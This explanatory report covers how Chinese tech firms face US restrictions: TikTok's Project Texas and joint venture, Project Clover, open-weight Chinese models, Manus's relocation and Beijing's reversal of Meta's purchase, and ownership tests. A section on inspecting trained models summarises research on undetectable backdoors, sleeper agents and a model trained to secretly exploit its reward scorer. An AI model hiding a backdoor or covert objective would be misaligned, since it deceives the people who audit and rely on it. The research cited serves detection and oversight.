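The department's argument about training was stronger than its argument about the number of lines of code, because it would apply even if inspectors had unlimited time. As long as ByteDance's engineers in China design the algorithm, they have a reason to want American data and an opportunity to shape what Americans see. Osawa, Efrati and Oster reported in *TikTok Still Has Key Software Developers in China* that important developers remained there despite the company's efforts to move the work elsewhere.

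### Project Clover in Europe

TikTok announced a European counterpart, Project Clover, in March 2023, and says it will cost €12 billion over ten years. TikTok stores European users' data by default in a protected environment, with data centres in countries including Ireland and Norway. NCC Group, a British security company, audits the access controls and monitors the flow of data.

Clover is a less ambitious plan than Project Texas for keeping ByteDance out. It did not create a separate company whose directors and staff a government could veto. It also limited access from China without ending it, so the Irish order to suspend transfers would have cut off thousands of employees.

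TikTok had told the Irish regulator that no European data was stored on Chinese servers, and it credits Clover's monitoring with finding some there. This is Clover's best result so far, though an embarrassing one for TikTok. So monitoring can find mistakes in a company's own assurances. But TikTok reported the problem itself, and the episode gives outsiders little idea of what the monitoring has missed.

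Europe relies more on the threat of fines and less on prior approval than Project Texas did. It also puts the burden of proof on the company, which helps the regulator a great deal when the main question is what Chinese officials might secretly demand.

### What the inspectors do in the joint venture

The TikTok joint venture has kept most of Project Texas and the subsidiary's name. As Gordon noted, the main difference is who owns it. Peter Navarro, Trump's trade adviser, said Oracle would be "the great firewall of America". Critics called the plan a rerun of one that had already failed, according to Bloomberg Government's *Oracle's Role in TikTok Security Panned as Rerun of Flawed Plan* (2025).

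The new ownership improves on the old arrangement in one respect. Under Project Texas, ByteDance owned the subsidiary responsible for blocking ByteDance's access. ByteDance now chooses one of the venture's seven directors and has no seat on the security committee, according to the White House fact sheet quoted by TechInformed. Staff can now refuse a request from Beijing without worrying that it came from their employer's owner.

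Oracle stores the data and the algorithm and helps the venture review source code. Other firms audit the security programme against published standards, including US government requirements for companies that handle data foreign adversaries might want, according to The Hacker News (2026). Social Media Today reported that the venture has obtained a certificate under one of these standards, ISO 27001. The certificate is worth having, but it certifies that an organisation manages information security systematically, and an auditor can award it without assessing why the feed shows one video and not another.

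Oracle inspects the venture's code, but its independence is open to question because it also owns 15 per cent of the venture and earns money by hosting it. If Oracle found serious manipulation and made it public, it would damage its own investment and might lose a large customer. Project Texas partly addressed this problem with a second code inspector, whom CFIUS had to approve. The venture has not published enough about its current inspectors to show whether they are as independent.

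Edward Markey, a Democratic senator who opposed the 2024 divestiture law, wrote to the venture's chief executive to ask for the missing details. Markey (2026) asked whether ByteDance had handed over the code once or keeps supplying it, which models the venture would retrain, and what data goes back to ByteDance. He also described a plausible way for ByteDance to get past the inspectors, which is to put a harmful change into an urgent security update. The venture would then have to choose between installing the update quickly and leaving users exposed while it checked. In a separate letter, Markey complained that Oracle had refused his staff's repeated requests for a briefing on its role.

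The government's assurance comes mainly from the venture itself. When the Office of Legal Counsel cleared TikTok for federal phones, it relied on a company letter saying that ByteDance's staff and systems may not "directly" access data in the secure American environment. That wording does not rule out the venture sending ByteDance reports based on the data.

A former employee says this is happening. *Procedural Motions (1) for Leave to File Amended Petition* (Ballou, 2026), a court filing on behalf of people challenging the TikTok deal, alleges that ByteDance staff still demand and receive aggregated data on Americans, meaning totals and averages for groups of users, and that the two businesses share software systems, AI models and some legal and personnel staff. The anonymous employee lost his job in the split and holds ByteDance stock that he believes the deal devalued, so he has reasons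 to resent the deal. If he is right, this data sharing is less dangerous than letting Beijing look up individual Americans, but it would help ByteDance keep improving the algorithm. It would also be evidence of the operational relationship that the 2024 law forbids.

According to the filing, the venture and ByteDance also jointly launched a feature that tracks users' precise GPS location. Local storage doesn't limit how much data an app collects. It can make collection look safer and so encourage the company to gather more, which would make any later leak worse.

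FDD (2026), a Washington think tank that takes a hard line on China, argues that the venture has inherited the old problems because earlier audits stalled over the size of the code. TikTok's account of 100 analysts working full-time is hard to reconcile with a complete stall, but neither side has published a list of what the inspectors finished reviewing. A short public report on which systems Oracle has reviewed and how often it has refused an update would settle more of this argument than another certificate.

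### What inspection can show about a trained model

Ordinary software follows rules that programmers write in code. If an app sends a phone's contact list to a server in Beijing, a line of code must make it do so, and a patient reviewer can find that line. Most of a trained model's behaviour comes instead from its parameters, the billions of numbers that the code loads. These can produce slanted answers even when the code is short and harmless. Reading the code shows how the model learns, but it doesn't reveal the slant.

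Code alone reveals little about what a recommendation system will show people. In March 2023 Twitter published much of the code for its recommendation algorithm but left out the trained parameters and the training data. Outsiders could see which signals the system considered, but they could not run it to check what it would show a particular person.

A recommendation algorithm can also change after an inspector approves it, so a single approval does not cover the versions users see later. In a 2022 paper on a system called Monolith, ByteDance researchers described a recommender that learns continuously from what users do and can update the live version within minutes. To supervise such a system properly, an inspector would need to keep records of the training data, the goals set for the algorithm and every manual intervention, and test the live feed with matched accounts.

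This makes the joint venture's promise to retrain the algorithm harder to assess. If its engineers start with random parameters and use only American data that they have checked, very little of what ByteDance's model learned should survive. If they start with ByteDance's parameters and adjust them, some of it may survive. Either way, the code and the training goals could still come from ByteDance. An algorithm that rewards watching time above everything else will recommend different videos from one that also rewards reliable news, even if both learn from the same users.

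Full access to a model doesn't guarantee that an inspector will find deliberately hidden behaviour. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that a dishonest trainer can build a classifier with a secret key. Anyone with the key can get the answer they want by making a tiny change to an input. No feasible amount of computing would let someone who can only query the classifier find even one input on which it differs from an honestly trained one. The proof relies on the same kind of mathematics as digital signatures. For some simple types of network, the researchers built backdoors that stay hidden even from an inspector who has all the parameters. They did not show this for large language models, and Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* experiment is more direct evidence that ordinary safety tests can miss hidden behaviour in such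 models.

Inspection can still find a lot when the inspectors have good access. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025) describes a test in which Anthropic researchers trained a model to secretly exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers, then asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. Three teams had the model's parameters and training data, and all of them found the hidden objective within three days. The fourth team could only send the model questions and did not find it.

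The training data greatly helped the successful teams, but developers are less willing to share it than anything else. Companies that publish their models' parameters, in China and elsewhere, usually keep the data private. Buyers of a closed model get even less access than the team that failed, since they can't be sure the developer won't change the model later.

### Running a Chinese model without its developer

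When a developer releases a model openly, users can download its parameters and run it on their own machines with software that anyone can examine. Their questions and the model's answers stay on those machines, so users don't have to rely on the developer's promises about data. A user who doubts this can disconnect the machines from the internet and see that the model still works, a test that nobody could perform on TikTok.

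Some older model file formats can run hidden commands when opened, so careful users choose formats that contain only numbers. Some models also come with extra code from the developer, which needs the same checks as any other software. If a company connects a model to email and the web so that it can act as an agent, the model can again send data out, and the company has to limit what the agent can reach.

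Most businesses do not want to run their own AI hardware, so they use a copy of the model on an American cloud service. Microsoft and Amazon began offering DeepSeek's R1 within two weeks of its release in January 2025. The customer's data then goes to Microsoft or Amazon, and DeepSeek receives nothing.

Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told the Senate in May 2025 that employees could not use DeepSeek's app because of the risk to data and the risk of Chinese propaganda in its answers. Microsoft was nevertheless selling access to DeepSeek's R1 model, which Smith said the company had been able to change to remove harmful effects. Treating the two differently is sensible because Microsoft controls the copy of R1 on its own servers but not the app.

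Changing a model's answers takes more work than moving the data. Perplexity, an American AI search company, retrained R1 in February 2025 to remove Chinese censorship. It asked experts to identify about 300 subjects that Beijing censors and used some 40,000 prompts to teach the model to answer questions on them. In Perplexity's own tests, this worked with little loss of ability at other tasks. But the method corrects only faults that the user already knows to look for, and it cannot rule out a hidden trigger.

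The chairmen of the two House committees that investigated Chinese AI put more weight on the risks that remain after open release. In the House Homeland Security Committee's report, they warn that people can adapt a model, rename it and build it into other products, which carry the original training without revealing its source. That is a good reason to require sellers to name the models in their products, but a weaker reason to fear a particular model, because thousands of people can test an open model and publish what they find.

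Open release does nothing to reassure officials who worry about hacking. A developer that hosts its own model can refuse a dangerous request or close an account, but it loses that control once anyone can download the parameters and remove the safeguards. An open model may therefore be the worst kind of Chinese AI for a government concerned about cyberattacks, even though it is the safest kind for protecting data.

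### Which models are open, and on what terms

Most of China's leading developers publish at least some of their models. DeepSeek, Moonshot, Zhipu and MiniMax have released the parameters of their main language models. Alibaba has released many versions of Qwen but kept some of the strongest closed. Tencent and Baidu have published models too.

ByteDance has openly released several secondary models. In 2025 these included Seed-OSS, a language model with 36 billion parameters; Seed-Coder, a programming model; BAGEL, which handles text and images; and a version of UI-TARS, which operates a computer by looking at its screen. Their licences all allow commercial use. The company has kept its main Doubao models closed, along with its video generator, Seedance, and its image generator, Seedream.

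A foreign business that wants to use ByteDance's best models therefore has to send its data to ByteDance or to a company that passes it on. BytePlus, ByteDance's cloud arm abroad, can handle those requests in data centres outside China, but this local storage has the same weaknesses as Project Texas and lacks its outside inspectors. ByteDance has a good commercial reason not to publish these models, because it sells access to them through its cloud business and other cloud companies could then sell them too.

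American companies such as Airbnb, DoorDash and Coinbase have readily adopted the open models. Many users chose them for their price and would have little interest in a closed Chinese service that cost almost as much as an American one.

Licence terms are becoming more restrictive. When Moonshot released Kimi K2 in July 2025, it required products with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, to display the model's name. Tencent's licences for several of its Hunyuan models exclude users in the European Union, Britain and South Korea. The House committees found that some newer Chinese licences require large commercial users to negotiate a separate agreement. Meta, an American company, set a similar condition for its Llama models in 2023, which applied to companies with more than 700 million monthly users.

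Beijing has conflicting aims. The State Council, China's cabinet, has called for an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence", according to the House committees, and researchers at a state academy have written about using cheap exports to bind foreign users to Chinese technology. Restricting foreign access to the best models would work against these aims, but Beijing has reportedly considered it, presumably because it does not want to give its rivals technology that has become valuable.

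Beijing could do this by adding advanced AI models to its list of restricted exports, as it did with recommendation technology in 2020. Users abroad would keep the copies they have, but a model can fall well behind newer ones within a year. A company that depends on Chinese models should therefore keep an alternative ready.

The table rates each measure against four concerns. "Met" means that a user need not rely on the Chinese developer's good behaviour.

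| Measure | Data reaching China | Secret changes to a model or feed in use | Slant or hidden behaviour from training | Beijing cutting off new versions | Who can check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local storage with access controls | Partly met | Not met | Not met | Not met | The host and outside auditors |
| Inspection of source code | Partly met | Partly met | Not met | Not met | Inspectors whom the company admits |
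| TikTok joint venture | Partly met | Partly met | Partly met, if retraining is thorough | Not met | The venture, Oracle and the US government |
| Open-weight model on the user's own machines | Met | Met | Partly met | Not met | Anyone with the hardware and skill |
| Open-weight model on an American cloud | Met | Met | Partly met | Not met | The cloud company; others can test the same published model |

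## Can a company reduce the risk by moving abroad or changing its owners?

Some Chinese founders have gone further than storing data abroad or publishing models. They have moved the whole company to Singapore or the United States and replaced Chinese shareholders with American ones. This can give them access to American capital and AI models, because several US rules depend on where a company has its headquarters or who holds its shares. Moving helps much less if the engineers stay in Beijing. It can also anger the Chinese government, which in April 2026 ordered Meta to give up Manus, an AI company that had moved to Singapore nine months earlier.

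### Why founders leave

Founders who move their companies abroad usually want access to American investors, Nvidia chips, American models and foreign customers. Critics call the move "Singapore-washing" when little changes besides the company's address.

The clearest advantage of moving abroad is access to AI models, since OpenAI and Anthropic sell in Singapore but not in China. Winning customers depends more on trust. A bank choosing an AI supplier will want to know who owns the supplier and where the people who can see the bank's data work.

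For chips, opening a foreign subsidiary is not enough, and the ultimate parent has to move too. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed in May that the licence requirement depends on where the ultimate parent is based.

Singapore has also become a less useful place to move to. Since November 2026, a company there has needed a licence for advanced chips unless it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States. The Singaporean government responded that it did "not condone companies using their association with Singapore to circumvent" other countries' laws (Ang, 2026, *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’*).

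Capital is where a move can make the most difference. A Treasury rule that took effect in January 2025 limits what Americans may invest in Chinese companies that work on semiconductors, quantum technology or AI. Lawyers often call it "reverse CFIUS" because it restricts American money going out. For general-purpose AI, the limits depend on how many calculations a developer uses to train a model:

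- above 10^23 operations, the American investor must notify the Treasury;
- above 10^25 operations, the investment is illegal.

Lower limits apply to some biological models, and the rule bans investment in AI for military or mass-surveillance purposes whatever its size.

Engineers estimate the number of operations used to train a model by multiplying six by the number of parameters the model uses for each token and by the number of tokens in its training data. DeepSeek's V3 used 37 billion parameters per token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. That is 33 times the notification threshold but only a third of the ban threshold. An American could therefore have invested in a company training a model like V3, but would have had to notify the Treasury.

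In December 2025 Congress wrote these limits into statute, broadened them and gave the Treasury 450 days to issue new regulations. The statute also covers companies under the direction or control of a country of concern, so changing shareholders may help less in future.

### Manus moves to Singapore

Xiao Hong's company, Butterfly Effect, dates from 2022 and had offices in Beijing and Wuhan. In March 2025 it launched Manus, an AI agent that can browse the web, analyse shares or write a report with little supervision. The software plans the work and passes the steps to existing Western models, according to Crellin (2026), in *China blocks Meta's $2B acquisition of AI startup Manus*. Butterfly Effect did not build its own large model. A company that relies on Western models has a strong reason to leave China, where it can't lawfully buy them.

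That spring Benchmark, a Silicon Valley venture-capital firm, led a $75 million investment in Butterfly Effect. Semafor reported in May that the Treasury had asked Benchmark whether the deal fell under the new rule. Benchmark's lawyers had approved it beforehand because Manus did not develop its own models and its parent was registered in the Cayman Islands. The argument about models has some force, since the rule's thresholds measure training. The Cayman registration helps very little, because a company with its headquarters or principal place of business in China counts as Chinese wherever it is registered. The Treasury has not announced any finding. John Cornyn, a Republican senator who had long campaigned for such limits, criticised Benchmark for subsidising an adversary.

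Butterfly Effect closed its Chinese offices in July 2025 and re-incorporated its parent company in Singapore. Chinese media reported that about 40 of its roughly 120 employees in China moved and that most of the others lost their jobs. The company also dropped a plan to offer a Chinese version of Manus with Alibaba's Qwen models. Crellin writes that the move let the company avoid both American limits on investment and Chinese rules that made it hard for AI start-ups to send intellectual property and capital abroad. Beijing therefore had reason to object before any American buyer appeared.

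By December Manus had annual recurring revenue of $100 million, and Meta bought it for more than $2 billion. Meta promised "no continuing Chinese ownership". By American standards this was about as complete a separation as a Chinese-founded company could achieve, because its headquarters, core staff and shares would all be outside China and its ultimate parent would be American.

### Beijing undoes the sale

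China's commerce ministry began examining the sale in January 2026. In March the authorities barred Xiao and his co-founder Ji Yichao from leaving the country, according to The Next Web's *China orders Meta to unwind its $2 billion acquisition of Manus* (2026). On 27 April the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's economic planning agency, prohibited the foreign investment and told the parties to withdraw from the deal. Its notice was one sentence long and gave no reasons. Meta said the purchase had "complied fully with applicable law".

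The law firm O'Melveny noted that the order referred to the Manus "project" rather than a particular legal entity, which suggests that the NDRC gave little weight to where the parent was registered. Even CGTN (2026), a Chinese state broadcaster, called Manus a Singapore-based company when it reported the decision.

Since the order is silent, outsiders have had to infer the reasons. Zhou (2026), in *The Meta-Manus deal*, suggests four:

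1. Engineers in China had largely developed the agent's algorithms and the system that coordinates several models, and sending such technology abroad may need official permission.
2. Manus reportedly depended on user and training data connected with China.
3. The authorities saw the move to Singapore as an attempt to avoid their rules.
4. They did not want a leading Chinese AI company to strengthen an American one.

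Zhou is a partner at JunHe, a Beijing law firm, and his interpretation fits the facts. The point about technology is weaker than it looks because Manus relied heavily on Western models. The last two reasons are more convincing. If regulators had allowed the sale of Manus, any Chinese AI start-up could have closed its Beijing office, waited six months and sold itself to an American buyer.

Beijing could undo a sale between Manus, a Singapore company, and Meta, a Californian one, because the founders were in China and could not leave, and Meta does a lot of business with Chinese advertisers. Meta reported about $18 billion of revenue from China in 2024, roughly nine times what it paid for Manus. Nobody has shown that officials threatened that revenue, but Meta had little reason to fight over a small purchase.

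The separation was awkward because Meta had described the two teams as deeply integrated. By June Meta had cut Manus off from its data systems and told staff to phase the product out (Stan, 2026, *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal*). Because Beijing had reversed the sale, Manus told certain users in August that it would delete whatever they had generated since 29 December, the day Meta acquired it. It gave them less than two weeks, until 23 August, to make copies, and attributed the deletion to unspecified regulatory requirements, as *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026) reported.

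The original Chinese backers arranged to buy the company back at Meta's price. The Financial Times reported in July that Tencent would take the largest share but remain a minority owner, and that Benchmark would not take part, according to 毕's *136亿！曝腾讯牵头赎回Manus* (2026). In October Butterfly Effect raised more than $500 million from Boyu Capital, IDG Capital, Tencent, ZhenFund and HSG, formerly the Chinese arm of the American firm Sequoia, according to AsiaOne's *Manus raises more than $639m after Meta exit* (2026). Manus was also considering a joint venture incorporated in China to prepare for a Hong Kong listing, in 2027 at the earliest. It now plans to hire in China again, according to China Money Network's *Manus Secures Over $500 Million Funding Post China’s Rejection of Meta’s Acquisition* (2026).

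Manus has done well commercially. By the summer, its revenue had reached an annual rate of about $400 million to $500 million, several times what it was when Meta bought the company, although one person familiar with the business doubted that it could keep growing so fast without Meta. But the move failed to make Manus less Chinese. It left Beijing partly to keep an American investor, but ended up with mainly Chinese investors.

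Butterfly Effect could also lose Anthropic as a supplier because of its new shareholders. If Tencent and the other Chinese investors together hold more than half of the company, Anthropic's ownership rule will exclude it even though its headquarters is in Singapore. The company can switch its agent to another model, but customers may notice the difference.

### HeyGen, MiniMax and TikTok

HeyGen, which makes videos of realistic talking avatars, left China earlier and has kept its independence. Joshua Xu and Wayne Liang started the company in Shenzhen in 2020 under the name Surreal and later moved its headquarters to Los Angeles. The Information reported that HeyGen dissolved its Shenzhen company and asked its Chinese investors, including IDG Capital, ZhenFund and an arm of Baidu, to sell their shares to Americans. In June 2024 it raised $60 million at a valuation of $500 million in a round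 led by Benchmark, which backed Manus a year later.

No American agency is known to have restricted HeyGen because of its origins, and Beijing did not stop it from leaving. It probably helped that HeyGen moved before the Treasury's rule took effect and before DeepSeek's success in January 2025 made Chinese officials more protective of AI companies. HeyGen was also much smaller when it left, and it did not sell itself to an American technology giant. One case is not enough to show which of these factors mattered most, but a founder starting today can no longer move before either event.

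MiniMax, the maker of the Hailuo video generator and the chatbot app Talkie, took the opposite course. It kept its headquarters in Shanghai, although it earned more than 70 per cent of its revenue outside mainland China in the first nine months of 2025, and it listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. Americans can generally buy its shares there because the Treasury's rule exempts most publicly traded securities, so MiniMax raised foreign capital without having to disguise its Chinese origins. American chip controls still apply to it, and American model developers can still refuse to supply it. Manus now seems to be heading the same way, with plans for a Chinese joint venture and a Hong Kong listing.

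TikTok was based outside China long before Washington forced the sale. It has headquarters in Los Angeles and Singapore, its chief executive, Shou Chew, is Singaporean, and it does not offer the app in mainland China. This did little to reassure Congress. At a Senate hearing in January 2024, Republican Senator Tom Cotton kept asking Chew about Chinese citizenship and Communist Party membership, even as Chew repeated that he was from Singapore.

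Cotton's questions were poor, but Chew's nationality could not have resolved concerns about TikTok's ties to China. TikTok had moved a subsidiary abroad, while its parent company and many of the engineers who wrote its code stayed in Beijing. HeyGen and Manus moved their parent companies, which matters more under most American rules. ByteDance could not easily do the same because its main market, most important apps and largest offices are all in China.

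### Six ways to decide whether a company is Chinese

Governments and AI developers use different tests, so the same company can be Chinese for one purpose and not for another.

| Rule | What brings a company within it | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 divestiture law | A base or registration in a foreign-adversary country; at least 20 per cent ownership by people or companies based there; or their direction or control | The company must sell a covered app or lose app stores and hosting |
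| BIS chip rules | Its own or its ultimate parent's headquarters in China | Suppliers need a licence to sell it advanced chips or rent it a large cluster |
| BIS affiliates rule | At least 50 per cent ownership by companies on the Entity List | It would share their export restrictions, but the rule is suspended |
| Treasury investment rule | A base or registration in China; at least 50 per cent of its shares, votes or board power in Chinese hands; or more than half of its business running through Chinese companies | Americans must report some AI investments and may not make others |
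| Anthropic's terms | More than 50 per cent ownership by companies with headquarters in places where Anthropic does not sell | Anthropic refuses to serve it |
| China's security review | Foreign control of a sensitive business that is Chinese in substance | Beijing can block or reverse an investment |

The affiliates rule is suspended until 10 January 2027, though it is often described as if it were in force. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued it in September 2025 to stop companies on the Entity List from trading through unlisted subsidiaries. The rule automatically restricts any company at least half owned by listed entities, "directly or indirectly, individually or in the aggregate" (BIS, 2025). Two listed companies with stakes of 30 and 20 per cent would be enough. BIS suspended the rule that November for a year, as part of a trade truce between Trump and Xi, and its *Extension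 of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) added two months. Until the suspension ends, a separate company owned by a listed one does not automatically share its restrictions. Careful suppliers will check their customers' owners anyway, because the extension is short.

The tests also differ on who counts as Chinese. Under the 2024 law, it depends on a shareholder's domicile, broadly their permanent home. Under the Treasury's rule, it depends on citizenship and residence, so a Chinese citizen living in Singapore still counts unless they are also an American citizen or hold a green card. Anthropic counts shares owned by companies and ignores the nationality of individual founders.

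### One company, six answers

Harbour, a hypothetical AI developer, has its headquarters in Singapore. Its Chinese founders own 25 per cent, several American investment funds own 60 per cent, and a Singaporean fund owns the remaining 15. Most of its engineers work in Beijing for a subsidiary that Harbour owns outright. Harbour trains its own models and sells a video app with a public gallery, which two million Americans use every month.

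If the founders live in Beijing, Harbour meets the 2024 law's definition of foreign-adversary control, because their 25 per cent stake is above the 20 per cent threshold. They could get below it by selling just over 5 per cent of the company, or by making their permanent homes in Singapore, in which case none of their shares should count. The government could still argue that Harbour's principal place of business is Beijing, because its engineers work there. When American judges decide which courts can hear a case, they usually treat the place where senior executives direct a company as its principal place of business. That test would favour Harbour if its executives really do work in Singapore. The government could also argue that people in China direct the company in practice. Even if Harbour met the definition, the law would not restrict its app until the president designated it.

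The chip rules set no ownership percentage. Harbour has its headquarters in Singapore and no parent, so it doesn't appear to be Chinese under them. It still needs a licence to receive advanced chips in Singapore, because American funds that each own a minority probably don't count as an American ultimate parent. Renting computing is riskier than it looks, because the Beijing subsidiary has its headquarters in China and a data centre would need a licence to rent it more than the permitted amount. If Harbour signed the contract in Singapore and let the engineers in Beijing use the chips, the data centre might be supplying the subsidiary indirectly. The Bureau of Industry and Security also expects suppliers to investigate direct or indirect Chinese ownership, so the founders' stake will attract questions even if it doesn't trigger the rule.

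The affiliates rule would not affect Harbour even if it came into force in January, because none of the shareholders is on the Entity List.

The founders' 25 per cent of the shares is well below the Treasury's threshold of half, but their share of the votes may not be. Many start-ups give founders shares with extra votes. If each of the founders' shares carried ten votes and every other share carried one, the founders would have 250 votes for every 75 held by everyone else, or 77 per cent of the total. Harbour would then count as Chinese even though Americans owned most of it.

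The engineers could produce the same result without any special shares. A foreign company is covered if more than half of its revenue, profit, capital spending or operating costs comes through Chinese companies that do the restricted AI work. Suppose Harbour spends $40 million a year on its Beijing subsidiary and $25 million on everything else. Harbour is covered because Beijing accounts for 62 per cent of its operating costs. If it also rents $60 million of computing through Singapore, that share falls to 32 per cent and Harbour is no longer covered under that part of the test, even though the rule is about Chinese AI expertise and the same people still write the code.

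Anthropic would accept Harbour under its ownership rule because no company based in China owns any part of it. Harbour could connect Anthropic's and OpenAI's models to its app from Singapore. But neither company offers its models in China, so Harbour's engineers in Beijing, who most need a coding assistant, would have to use a different one.

To Beijing, Harbour looks like a Chinese business with American owners. Zhou explains that China's definition of control includes majority ownership and smaller stakes that give an investor material influence over staff, finance or technology. The American funds together already hold 60 per cent. If one of them, or a company like Meta, tried to buy the rest, Chinese officials would have an even stronger claim to review the deal than they had with Manus, which had at least closed its Chinese offices.

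Harbour could easily solve several of its American problems by moving the founders and giving every share one vote. The engineers in Beijing are a harder problem, and they affect nearly every test, including those that do not mention staff. Selling Harbour to an American parent would also improve its position on chips, as it would no longer need a licence in Singapore, but Beijing has just reversed a sale of that kind.

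### What Beijing can forbid

China can restrict the export of technology, the movement of people and the sale of companies. It has already used its technology export controls to stop ByteDance from selling TikTok's algorithm. Moving a company abroad can count as an export even without a buyer, because the engineers in Singapore will need source code and training methods developed in China.

Controls on people are harder to plan for because they are often informal. In February 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid travelling to the United States, partly for fear that they would reveal secrets. The authorities went much further with Manus's founders, barring them from leaving China. A company can change its registration quickly, but a founder who has family in China or returns for a meeting remains within the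 authorities' reach for years.

Beijing's power over sales comes from security-review rules that took effect in 2021. A foreign investor who wants control of a business in a sensitive field, including important information technology, must apply for review before the deal goes ahead. The review has three stages of 15, 30 and 60 working days, so a difficult case takes about five months, and the government can extend the last stage. It can then approve the deal, attach conditions or forbid it. Zhou believes Manus is probably the first publicly reported case of Beijing using these rules to forbid a foreign takeover of an AI company.

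American companies face a similar process when a Chinese buyer wants to acquire them. Zhou compares the Chinese system with CFIUS because both give officials wide discretion and put the substance of a deal ahead of its legal form. Beijing objected to Manus and Washington objected to TikTok, and both refused to accept that a foreign address had changed where the technology and people came from.

China's rules on stock-market listings are another obstacle. Since 2023 its securities regulator has required companies that are Chinese in substance to register before they list abroad, even if the parent is foreign. In deciding which companies qualify, the regulator considers where their operations, revenue and assets are and whether most of their senior managers are Chinese. Shein, an online clothing retailer that moved from Nanjing to Singapore, sells almost nothing in China but makes most of its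 clothes there. In 2025 British regulators approved its prospectus for a London listing, Reuters reported, but Shein could not get approval from Beijing and turned to Hong Kong.

The restrictions may now affect companies at an earlier stage. In April 2026 the NDRC said it would examine foreign investment, especially from America, in Chinese AI companies much more closely, according to *China Nixes Meta-Manus Tie-Up*. A start-up that takes American money therefore risks trouble in China, while one that takes money from Tencent instead will look more Chinese to American customers and suppliers.

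Bloomberg Law's *China Blocks Meta’s $2 Billion Acquisition of AI Firm Manus* (2026) predicted that the decision would have a chilling effect on the Chinese AI industry. It may also have the unintended effect of driving founders out of China earlier, when Beijing has less chance to stop them. Manus got into trouble because it had built its product in China before it left. An ambitious founder could conclude that it is safer to start in Singapore or California, before there is any Chinese technology to export or any Chinese company to sell. These founders would have to give up the large pool of AI engineers in Beijing, Shanghai and Shenzhen, or hire some of them through a subsidiary and end up with Harbour's problems.

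An existing company's remaining option is to split in two, with separate owners, staff and code for China and the rest of the world. If each half then develops its own technology, each government has less reason to object to the other half's owners. But the two small developers must each pay for training, and the foreign half starts with code written in China, so it may still need Beijing's permission to leave.

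## What have lawsuits, lobbying and political bargaining achieved?

A Chinese company that can't move abroad can challenge American restrictions in court, lobby against them or hope that Beijing negotiates them away. Lawsuits gave TikTok more than four extra years in the United States, and they have recently started to help companies on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies, including Alibaba. ByteDance's lobbying did not stop the 2024 divestiture law. TikTok stayed in the country because the American and Chinese governments struck a bargain, which leaves the app dependent on the US president.

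### Why TikTok and WeChat users won in 2020

On 6 August 2020 Trump signed one order against TikTok and another against WeChat, Tencent's messaging app. Both relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, which lets a president restrict dealings with foreigners after declaring an emergency. The Commerce Department then drew up the prohibitions, starting with a ban on new downloads.

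Congress had barred presidents from using those powers to regulate, even indirectly, the exchange of informational materials such as films and photographs, or personal messages that transfer nothing of value. On 27 September Judge Carl Nichols in Washington blocked the download ban on TikTok hours before it was due to start. The government argued that it was regulating business with ByteDance, not what people posted. Nichols thought that stopping Americans from sharing videos was the whole purpose of the ban. A month later three people who made videos for TikTok persuaded a judge in Pennsylvania to block the remaining prohibitions.

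WeChat's users, not its owner Tencent, brought the case over the app on First Amendment grounds. Judge Laurel Beeler in California accepted that many Chinese speakers in the United States had no real substitute for WeChat. She saw little evidence that banning it for everyone would solve the government's security problem, and suggested keeping it off government devices instead.

These court orders were all preliminary, meaning they held things in place until a court decided the case. No court reached a final decision, because Joe Biden withdrew both of Trump's orders in June 2021. But the delay helped TikTok a great deal. Its monthly American users grew from about 100 million in August 2020 to about 170 million by 2024, which made shutting it down far more awkward for any politician.

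### Montana's ban, and the defeat of 2025

In May 2023 Montana became the first state to ban TikTok outright. The law would have fined TikTok and any app store that offered it $10,000 a day from January 2024. TikTok sued, and paid for a second lawsuit by a group of Montana users. Judge Donald Molloy blocked the law in November 2023. He thought it probably violated the First Amendment and that Montana was intruding on foreign policy, which belongs to the federal government. The state said it was protecting consumers, but Molloy found that its lawmakers seemed more interested in China.

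TikTok could not use most of these arguments against the 2024 law. The limits on emergency powers apply to a president who relies on the 1977 act, but Congress can pass a new law without them, and it can also make foreign policy. That left TikTok with its free-speech argument, which the Supreme Court unanimously rejected, holding that protecting Americans' data justified the burden on speech. The justices also had a much fuller record than the judges who ruled in 2020, including years of failed negotiations over a security agreement.

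The early victories therefore delayed the danger without removing it. They also showed TikTok's opponents that they needed a statute.

### Suing over the Pentagon's list

Much of the litigation by Chinese technology companies now concerns the Pentagon's list. *Alibaba sues the US Defense Department* (Tang, 2026) reports that the June 2026 edition names 188 entities. Alibaba and Baidu are among them. A listing bars a company from Pentagon contracts and, from 2027, stops the Pentagon from buying its products through third parties. It does not freeze the company's assets or stop Americans from using its products, but it does frighten private customers.

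Xiaomi, the phone maker, won the first big case. The Pentagon listed it in January 2021 under an older law, when listing a company also barred Americans from investing in it. The evidence included a Chinese ministry's award to Xiaomi's founder and the company's plans to invest in 5G and AI. Judge Rudolph Contreras blocked the listing in March, noting that these technologies were becoming standard in consumer electronics. In May the Pentagon agreed to remove Xiaomi from the list.

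Later companies have faced a broader law. Contreras had read "affiliated with" the Chinese military as requiring something close to control. In December 2024 Congress defined the phrase as being "in close formal or informal association", which covers far more companies.

Hesai, which makes laser sensors for cars, and DJI, the drone maker, both lost their lawsuits in 2025, but in August 2026 the D.C. Circuit reversed the Hesai ruling and part of the DJI one. The 2025 rulings therefore don't prove that such lawsuits are hopeless, though people often cite them as proof.

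Hesai's lawsuit gave the Pentagon a chance to improve its case for listing the company. In August 2024 the trade newsletter WTTL relayed a Financial Times report that the Pentagon would drop Hesai from its list because government lawyers thought they could not win in court. The Pentagon did cancel the listing that October, but it immediately listed Hesai again with more evidence.

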